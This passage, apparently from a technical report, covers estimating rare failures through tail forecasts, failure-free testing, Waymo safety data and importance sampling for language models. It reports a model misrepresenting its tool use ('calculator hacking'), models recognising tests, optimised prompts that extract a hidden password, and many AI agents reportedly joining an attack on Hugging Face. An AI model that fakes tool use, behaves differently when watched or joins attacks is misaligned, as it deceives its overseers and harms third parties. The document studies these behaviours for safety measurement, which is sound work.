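If a cluster makes up one query in 10,000, there is a 90 percent chance that it is absent from an evaluation set of 1,000 queries but appears in a deployment of 100,000. The ten highest evaluation scores then all come from ordinary queries. The line fitted to them may predict the worst ordinary query well, but the forecast is too low by however much the rare cluster exceeds it, and this error can easily be larger than the rank term.

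### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried changing the model to fit the forecast better. They defined a forecastability loss, the squared gap between the forecast and actual highest scores over a range of deployment sizes, and adjusted the model's parameters to reduce it. At first this often made models more predictable by making them fail more. So they blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on an individual case, and added a penalty for losing performance or departing from the original behaviour.

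In the first experiment, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters received a one-word password and an instruction never to reveal it. The score measured the probability that the model's next word would be the password. About 0.3 percent of the prompts contained text that an optimisation program had designed to extract the password. Each evaluation set had 44 prompts and each deployment set had 891, so the optimised prompts were usually absent from evaluation and present in deployment. The researchers trained on 33 passwords, tested on seven others, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

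In the second experiment, a program had to cross an 8-by-8 grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps. Most grids had no traps, but about 0.15 percent were full of them. The score was the program's regret, the amount by which its expected reward fell short of the best possible. Evaluation sets had 96 grids and deployment sets had 1,920, with 30 random seeds.

The table shows how many times smaller the forecast's squared error became. Calibration means correcting the forecasts with a formula fitted to past errors, and ordinary fine-tuning means training the model directly to fail less.

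| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | less than 20 | 6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | less than 20 | 15 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and calibration | less than 20 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, the typical error in forecasting the worst leak probability fell from a factor of more than 50 to about 2. Forecastability training and ordinary fine-tuning both reduced the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, but ordinary fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour in unrelated conversations more than a hundred times as much. On the grid, forecastability training cut the worst regret by a factor of 3.5 and raised the average reward by 27%. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the worst regret by a factor of 2.6.

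The gain was much smaller in a larger model, with 8 billion parameters. Over three seeds, the squared error of its password forecasts fell by a factor of only 1.4, or 1.65 with calibration. The larger model's forecasts were more accurate before training, which left less room for improvement, but after training they were much less accurate than the small model's.

In both experiments, the researchers built the rare cluster themselves and included it in the training data. The test used seven new passwords but the same ways of attacking them. The results therefore show that training can bring a known kind of rare failure into line with the forecast, but they are not evidence that it would do the same for a kind the developers had never thought of.

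Fitting a better curve would not help with such a failure either. If the sample misses the failure, the fitted ξ and the forecast are the same as if it were impossible, as with the earlier one-in-a-million loss of 10 million dollars. Estimating its probability requires knowledge of how the system works or a deliberate search for failures.

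## How many failure-free tests would be enough?

A tester who sees no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate without assuming a shape for the tail. But doubling the number of tests only halves that limit, so a system that must almost never fail may need more tests than anyone can run.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test independently with probability p. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5 percent chance:

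(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n independent tests without failing, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ten thousand passes put the limit at 0.03 percent, or about 1 in 3,300. A limit of one in a million takes 3 million passes. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. If the system fails once during the test, the 95 percent limit rises to 4.7/n, and if it fails twice, to 6.3/n.

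To pass, a system usually needs a true failure rate far below the limit. To have a 95 percent chance of passing 3 million tests in a row, it must fail no more than about once in 58 million cases. Most systems that fail once in 2 million cases, half the allowed rate, would not pass.

If a test fails and the developers repair the fault, the earlier passes were on a different system, so strictly the count of failure-free tests starts again from zero. The repair may also have hardly lowered the failure rate, because of Koopman's ceiling on what fixing failures can achieve.

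### Critical software

Aviation regulators generally allow catastrophic failures of an aircraft system no more than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish reliability at this level. They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 10 billion. But two teams can misread the same specification or mishandle the same difficult input. Showing that joint failures are that rare would take as much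 testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini examined what a clean record implies about the future in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about the failure rate and initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of passing n cases is then the integral of (1 − p)^n over p, which is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the chance of passing n + N cases by the chance of passing n gives the chance that the next N pass as well:

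(n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

A system that has handled n cases without a failure has only about an even chance of handling the next n without one. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar result for hours of operation. An assessor could be confident of a one-in-a-billion failure rate after a feasible test only if they were almost sure of it beforehand.

### Driving

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a fleet does no worse takes 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

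Waymo has now almost reached the first figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. But those miles include at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a 2026 article on tucson.com, reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

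Even if that was the only death, the upper limit is 4.7 deaths in 271.3 million miles, or 1.7 per 100 million, which is above the human rate. At the human rate, we would expect about three deaths over this distance, with a 20 percent chance of seeing at most one. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo does not yet compare fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

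Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. These counts follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three crashes are few, but 58 were expected, so the difference is clear. The 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85 percent below 58. The first row includes fatal crashes, but a death counts no more than a serious injury.

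Waymo made this comparison itself, using public crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed papers. It adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The comparison covers only surface streets, in cities without much snow. The injury results are fairly described as "unequivocal", the word Waymo (2026) used for the data, but the data cannot yet support such a claim about deaths.

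An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, covered about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Across all the cities, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, close to the company's own figure.

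### Replaying a million conversations

Chatbots handle cases much faster than cars do, and developers can reuse old cases to test a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response.
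3. Use a language model to check the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour and to search for new ones.
4. Treat the share of responses with each kind of misbehaviour as a forecast, and compare it with the actual share after release.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of its GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times as large.

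*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual figure was 35.2. They also compared the simulation with assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 cases. The team had revised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the results.

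OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance that a million conversations contain it is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5 percent.

A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures every day. A sample would need 30 million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of including one.

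The rule of three also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the checks catch only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed more cautiously that their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. The chance of missing any of them is below 5 percent only if each is common enough to appear about 20 times on average, instead of three. From 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, they could therefore rule out only new kinds that occur more often than about 1 in 35,000 responses, whereas the rule of three would have given 1 in 230,000.

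The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. It would have caught calculator hacking in advance when applied to a simulation of an earlier release, but that behaviour was fairly common. This one success is limited evidence that the audit detects everything that appears ten times.

### When use differs from the test

A failure-free record is evidence only about cases like those tested. A million tests without a failure would normally give an upper limit of 3 in a million on the failure rate. But if one future case in a thousand falls outside the tested conditions, the limit is about 1 in 1,000, and more tests of the same kind will not lower it.

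A model's success rate can depend heavily on the operational profile, which is software engineers' term for how often different inputs occur in actual use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly answered 91 percent of the questions in one reading test and 55 percent in another. Its success rate would be about 87 percent for someone whose questions resemble the first test nine times in ten and the second test otherwise, and about 59 percent for someone with the opposite mix.

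OpenAI's method starts from real conversations to keep this difference small, but the sample excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and software that calls the model directly. Williams and colleagues also tried to separate errors caused by changes in users' messages from those caused by an unrealistic simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for a release much like the previous one, but people may use a model with major new abilities quite differently.

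A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 99 to 100 percent of the conventional test cases as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. A long run of passes in a conventional test may therefore show only how a model behaves when it can tell it is being tested.

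For driving, the untested conditions include other types of road. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and the tucson.com article reports that in May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to fix how its cars operate around construction sites. Even a long record on city streets could not have settled whether the cars were ready for those sites.

### When tests fail together

The rule of three multiplies the chances of passing each test, which is correct only if the tests are independent. To see what dependence does, record each failure as 1 and each pass as 0, and let v be the variance of one record. Suppose every pair of records has correlation ρ (rho). The variance of the sum then includes n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of ρv, so the variance of the average is

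(v/n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Independent tests would give an average with the same variance if their number were

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the correlation ρ between tests is 0.01, 10,000 tests are equivalent to about 99 independent ones. A million tests are equivalent to just under 100, and the limit for any number of tests is 1/ρ.

A test set can easily reach this level of correlation. Suppose developers write 99 questions and produce 101 versions of each by changing names and wording. If the model either passes every version of a question or fails every version, the 9,999 tests contain only 99 independent results. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

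The effective number describes the error of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of no failures, which also depends on how failures cluster. Suppose instead that all tests in a run share one failure rate, which varies from run to run according to a beta distribution, a standard model for uncertain probabilities. With 10,000 tests and the same correlation of 0.01, the limit on the average failure rate is then about 0.65 percent, much lower than 3 percent but still more than 20 times the limit for independent tests.

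Piekniewski's pixel simulation in *Fat tails are weird* shows that a far smaller correlation can matter. A shared random shift of at most 0.012 gives any two of the 80,000 pixels a correlation of only about 0.0006. Yet their average varies as much as the average of about 1,700 independent pixels would, and its standard deviation is almost seven times what the usual formula predicts.

Piekniewski moves from this result to fat-tailed distributions, but the simulation has none because the shift and the pixel values are bounded. Relative to its actual standard deviation, the average even has thinner tails than a Gaussian. The predicted spread is wrong because the pixels depend on each other. A tester who looked only for extreme values in individual pixels would find nothing unusual.

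Copies of one AI model share the same weights, so one cause can make many of them fail at once. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a single attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Adding prior evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have a mathematical proof about part of the code, the record of an earlier version, or simulation results. For example, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations provide evidence about fatal crashes without requiring hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but they cover only crashes that human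 drivers have already had.

Bayesian inference combines such evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most ε. The method then finds the prior that fits this belief and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

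Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the failure rate is at most b, where b is larger than ε. The worst prior puts the 90 percent exactly at ε, where a clean record is least likely among the rates the assessor believes in. It puts the other 10 percent just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. After n passes, the odds in favour of the claim are

(0.9/0.1) · e^(n(b − ε)).

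If ε is one in a million and b is one in 100,000, about 83,000 passes bring the assessor's confidence in the claim to 95 percent. The rule of three requires 300,000 passes, but its 95 percent is how often a system at the limit would fail at least once during the test, not a degree of belief.

The saving depends on the initial confidence. If it is 50 percent, conservative Bayesian inference requires 327,000 passes, more than the rule of three does. An assessor who claims 90 percent when only 50 percent is justified, and stops after 83,000 passes, should be 68 percent confident. If the initial statement concerns b itself, no number of passes raises the guaranteed confidence above 90 percent, because the remaining 10 percent of the probability could lie just above b, and the tests would hardly ever reveal the difference.

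Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take a related approach to language models. They define reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. Their statistical model groups tasks into areas such as coding and reasoning, uses results on one kind of coding task to inform estimates for another, and weights the areas by an operational profile. It uses a range of priors rather than a single one and reports the highest and lowest estimates.

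They illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads in three of ten tosses. Their priors are beta distributions with two parameters, each between 1 and 3. They give the estimated chance of heads as 0.31 to 0.38, but the extreme priors in their set give 4/14 and 6/14, so the range should be 0.29 to 0.43.

With a failure-free record, the range can be much wider. Consider priors for the failure rate p with a density proportional to p^(a − 1), where a smaller a puts more weight on rates near zero. After n passes, the chance that the next N cases pass is about

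[n/(n + N)]^a.

If N equals n, the answer is 50 percent for a = 1 and 93 percent for a = 0.1. These figures are the same for a thousand tests and for a billion, so a larger test does not narrow the range if the planned use grows in proportion.

The experiments tested four models on two coding and two reading benchmarks. Failures were common, with coding scores between 42 and 49 percent, so the results provide little evidence about how well the method works when failures are extremely rare. The method also assumes that each task starts in a new session without memory of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents whose tasks depend on each other through memory or tools.

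### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can also limit how many cases a system handles at first and expand only if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini analyse this practice for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021). They ask how likely the next stage is to be safe, given the record so far and some initial confidence in the system.

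Suppose the developer is initially 90 percent confident that the system has no fault that could cause a failure. In the other 10 percent of cases, it has an unknown failure rate q. After n passes, the chance that the next N cases pass is

[0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − q)^(n + N)]/[0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − q)^n].

A high q is unlikely to have survived the first n cases, and a low q is unlikely to cause a failure in the next N. The greatest danger comes from a value in between. Choosing the worst q for each stage gives these upper limits:

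| Size of the next stage, relative to the failure-free record so far | Highest chance of a failure in that stage |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.4% |
| The same size | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 7.3% |
| Any size | 10% |

Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant assessor would put the chance of a failure in a stage of the same size at 50 percent. The initial confidence reduces this to at most 2.6 percent, and smaller stages reduce it further. The chance of any failure over the system's whole life cannot exceed the initial 10 percent, however many stages there are.

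These limits are too high for an aircraft, where even a 0.4 percent chance of a catastrophe would be unacceptable. They are more useful when a failure does limited damage and the developer can stop the system quickly. Small stages then expose fewer people before the first failure reveals a fault, but they do not limit that failure's severity. If losses are fat-tailed, a single early failure could do most of the damage.

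The calculation also requires each stage to resemble the ones before it. A release to more users may attract people who try to make the system fail, and a fleet that expands to a new city meets different roads. Developers also change the system. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because a single version would have too few for a useful comparison. A failure-free record for an old version supports moving a new version to a larger stage only if separate evidence shows that the update did not add a rare fault.

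## Can rare failures be sampled deliberately and still be counted fairly?

If failures are too rare for ordinary testing to find, a tester can deliberately choose cases in which they are more common. Such a test greatly overstates the failure rate in use, but the tester can correct it if they know how much more often they chose each case than it occurs in use. This can reduce the number of tests needed by a factor of thousands, but the correction factors can themselves have a fat tail.

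### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws cases from a new distribution, the proposal, and gives each case x the weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where p(x) is its probability in use and q(x) its probability under the proposal. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of tests. Let F(x) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average because q(x) cancels,

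Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x) = Σ p(x) · F(x),

provided that q(x) is above zero for every failure that can occur in use.

Suppose one driving case in 1,000 is foggy, and a car fails in 1 percent of foggy cases and never otherwise. Its failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester runs 10,000 cases, half of them in fog, and sees about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, which matches the true rate of 1 in 100,000. The relative standard error is about 14 percent. Direct sampling would need about 5 million cases to produce 50 failures.

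The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, and a single test would give the exact answer. Nobody can build it without already knowing the failure rate, but practical proposals can aim to approximate it.

The method also works for an expected loss, with the size of the loss in place of F(x), and it can remove an infinite variance. Suppose we know that the fire insurer's claims have a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1 million dollars. A simulation can draw claims from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7 instead, which makes huge claims much more frequent. After weighting, a claim of x million counts as (1.5/0.7) · x^0.2 million. The weighted claims have a tail exponent of 3.5, so their variance is finite, and 1,000 simulated claims give the mean with a standard error of about 1.4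 percent. The insurer can't do this, because it has only its past claims and doesn't know the distribution they came from.

### Splitting

Splitting, also called subset simulation, reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For a collision, these might be coming within five metres of another car, then within two metres, and so on. If each event E₁, E₂, ..., Eₘ includes the next, then

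P(Eₘ) = P(E₁) · P(E₂ given E₁) · ... · P(Eₘ given Eₘ₋₁).

The tester keeps the runs that reach the first event, makes varied copies of them, finds the share of copies that reach the second event, and repeats the process for each later event.

A one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages with a probability of 0.1 each. With 1,000 independent runs in a stage, the squared relative error of that stage is 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. These squared errors roughly add up over the six stages, so the relative error of the product is

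√(6 × 0.009) ≈ 23 percent,

from 6,000 runs. Direct sampling needs about 18 million runs for the same precision. The size of the stages matters too. If the tester divides the same 6,000 runs between two stages with a probability of one in a thousand each, the error is above 80 percent.

In practice the runs are not independent, because copies resemble the run they came from. If 1,000 runs carry only as much information as 250 independent ones, the error doubles to about 46 percent.

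Splitting also needs a score that shows how close a run came to failing, and some failures offer none. For example, an AI agent either deletes important data or doesn't, and the runs in which it doesn't may all look alike. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the ideal score would be the chance of an eventual failure, given what the agent has done so far. But at the start of a run, this chance is the probability that the tester wants to estimate.

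### When the weights have a fat tail

Importance sampling can badly underestimate risk if the proposal rarely samples some of the conditions that cause failures. Suppose the car also fails in 1 percent of cases with low sun, which are as common as fog. The true failure rate is now 2 in 100,000. A tester who doesn't know about the low-sun failures again runs 5,000 cases in fog and draws the other 5,000 from ordinary driving. About five of those have low sun, and there is a 95 percent chance that none of the five fails. If none does, the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate, and its apparent standard error is still only 14 percent.

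In the remaining 5 percent of tests, the car fails in low sun, usually once. That failure has a weight of 2, compared with 0.002 for a failure in fog, and it raises the estimate to about 21 in 100,000, ten times the true rate. The estimate is right on average but nearly always too low.

The weights in this example never exceed 2. In other cases they have no upper limit, and their variance can be infinite. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, illustrate this with two exponential distributions. Let the target have mean 1 and density e^(−x), and the proposal mean 1/3 and density 3e^(−3x). The weight is then e^(2x)/3, which exceeds t when x exceeds log(3t)/2. Under the proposal, the probability of this is

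e^(−3·log(3t)/2) = (3t)^(−1.5).

The weights therefore have a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5 and a mean of 1. They behave exactly like the fire insurer's monthly claims divided by 3 million, so their average is usually too low and settles slowly. (Vehtari and colleagues describe 1 and 1/3 as the rates of the two distributions, but the variance is infinite only if they are the means.)

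The variance of the weights is infinite whenever the proposal's mean is half the target's or less. A proposal that is too wide is much safer. If its mean is 3, no weight exceeds 3.

A common precaution is to draw a fixed share λ of the cases from the original distribution. Then q(x) is never below λp(x), so no weight exceeds 1/λ, and the tester needs at most 1/λ times as many cases as direct sampling would for the same precision. But this doesn't help the tester find neglected failures, which turn up only in the ordinary cases, at their ordinary rate. The low-sun test already does this with λ = 1/2, and it still misses half of the failure rate 95 percent of the time.

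### A diagnostic for the weights

Vehtari and colleagues use extreme value theory to check the weights and to reduce the influence of the largest ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the largest of the S weights. The number to take is S/5 or 3√S, whichever is smaller, so for 10,000 weights it is 300.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them.
3. Replace them with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, but let none exceed the largest original weight.
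4. Warn the user if the estimated shape parameter ξ is above 0.7.

For a power law, ξ is 1/α. Vehtari and colleagues (who write k for ξ) found in theory and simulations that reliability declines gradually as ξ rises:

| Shape ξ | Tail exponent α | Behaviour of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | above 3 | Very stable, even without smoothing |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 2 to 3 | Finite variance, but larger errors as ξ approaches 1/2 |
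| 1/2 to 0.7 | 1.43 to 2 | Infinite variance without smoothing, but useful results with it |
| above 0.7 | below 1.43 | Impractically slow convergence and unreliable error bars |

The two exponential distributions give a ξ of 0.67, just inside the usable range. An estimate from 300 weights has a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily fall on either side of the limit.

The mean weight is the share of the target distribution that the proposal can reach, which is never above 1. Vehtari and colleagues say that the weights have no mean if ξ is 1 or more, so an estimate of ξ above 1 can't describe the far tail correctly. It is still a good reason to distrust the result, because it means the sampled weights are extremely uneven.

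Smoothing cannot fix a bad proposal. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022), which applies the method to models built from differential equations, warns that no change to the weights can correct for a proposal too far from its target. The diagnostic also cannot detect failures that the sample missed. In the low-sun example, all the weights are small, so the diagnostic would give no warning.

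### Estimating the chance of a single token

Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a random input leads a model to rank a given token as the most likely next one. To estimate the true probabilities, they ran 4.3 billion inputs of each of eight kinds through each of three small models, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The rarest of these tokens rank first only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so their estimated probabilities have a relative standard error of about 50 percent.

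Each estimation method had only 65,536 runs. Two methods used importance sampling, drawing more often from inputs likely to produce the token. Two others extrapolated from ordinary runs. The simpler of these fitted a Gaussian and was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The better one split the model's internal state in each run into two uncorrelated parts, then paired every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial runs. This would be accurate if the two parts were independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Importance sampling performed best overall.

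Importance sampling works only if it can find some inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of that hash's probability, 1 in 2^256. They therefore still see promise in extrapolation. They also acknowledge that the failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions in the world, not a single token.

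They scored an estimate e of a true probability t as t/e − log(t/e) − 1, which is infinite when e is zero. Many of their estimates were exactly zero, so they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody knows in real use.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite:

∫ (u − t)/(u + c)^a du from t to e.

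The small constant c keeps the score finite at zero, and a larger a increases the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. Setting a = 2 and c = 0 gives Wu and Hilton's score, which penalises a tenfold underestimate by 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate by 1.4.

Parulekar and Liu also tested a splitting method that works on the model's internal states. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did better than Wu and Hilton's pairing method in two models and nearly tied with it in the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the pairing method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A tester therefore has to decide which kind of error is worse before choosing a method.

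### Rare inputs

Later studies estimate the rates of more realistic failures. Most rely on failures that occurred during sampling, rather than on forecasts that extend a line fitted to the highest scores.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing names and numbers. They took the majority vote of several answers from a model and counted a wrong or tied vote as a failure. The failures were very unevenly spread across versions. In one problem about juggling, 82 percent of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue.

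This clustering makes importance sampling efficient. Kim and colleagues began with uniform sampling, then raised the probability of the names and numbers that appeared in failures over several rounds. They estimated the failure rate by sampling from the final distribution, mixed with some uniform sampling to limit the importance weights. In the best case, uniform sampling would have needed 156 times as many model runs for the same precision. If failures had been spread evenly, no other distribution would have done better than uniform sampling.

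The estimates had relative standard errors of about 1 percent at failure rates between 0.1 and 0.01 percent. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed in 0.0254 percent of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct in 0.0614 percent, 2.4 times as often. Both would score above 99.9 percent on an ordinary benchmark. Direct sampling would need about 39 million cases to measure the lower rate with a relative standard error of 1 percent.

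"Five nines" means 99.999 percent reliability, which is stricter than the rates that Kim and colleagues report measuring at this precision. They also excluded model-problem pairs with too few observed failures, so their results don't show how well the method works when the first failure is hard to find.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used splitting to study runaway output length. Its system, RareTrap, generates prompts from random numbers by a fixed rule. It keeps the prompts with the longest responses, varies them, and repeats until enough responses exceed a chosen limit. If each of the first three stages keeps a tenth of the prompts, and 40 of the 200 responses in the fourth exceed the limit, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

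Response length suits splitting because it gives a natural series of worsening events. RareTrap also doesn't need access to a model's internals, so Eshra and colleagues could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight models. They found runaway responses in all twelve.

However, the prompts come from a rule rather than from users, and the estimates changed substantially when Eshra and colleagues used a different rule. They call the probabilities "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. An operator can use the figures to compare two models fairly under the same rule, but not to predict how many runaway responses will occur on a given day.

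### Rare responses to the same input

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful response separately for each request. They draw responses from a proposal model that produces harmful responses more often, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. With 500 responses, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful responses 95 percent of the time.

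The check is weak for rare failures, because the direct estimates used 10,000 responses per request. If the probability of a harmful response is 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise figure for one wording is a poor guide to the risk in deployment.

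Weights are harder to control for long responses, because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 10 percent higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.1^200, or about 190 million. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise a proposal for departing from the original model, and strengthen the penalty when a few weights begin to dominate.

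They tested this on more than 300 harmless, easily checked events, such as the appearance of a particular token, with reference probabilities as low as one in a billion. For token events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the work of building the proposal. Its precision was still modest. With 128 responses per estimate from the small model GPT-2, 95 percent of estimates for such events were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

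Importance sampling is less reliable when failures take several forms. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compared it with extrapolation from a version of the model in which failures were common. Importance sampling was more accurate for short pieces of code with only one way to fail. For longer code with several kinds of failure, it was sometimes far off, because the proposal distribution did not always reproduce every kind. Extrapolation avoided these large errors. Across the whole study, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

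One remedy is to combine several proposals. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They drew samples with different degrees of bias towards difficult text and weighted each story by its original probability divided by its average probability across the proposals. A story then gets a huge weight only if every proposal gives it a much lower probability than the original model does. But Yang and colleagues report that this method found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

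*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no separate proposal. Suppose the original model has begun 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and five of them look likely to end in the failure. The method replaces the 100 with 50 copies drawn from those five, which share their total weight of 0.05 and so weigh 0.001 each, and 50 drawn from the other 95, which share 0.95. The original model then continues all 100. If ten of the first 50 and none of the other 50 end in the failure, the estimate is 10 × 0.001, or 1 percent.

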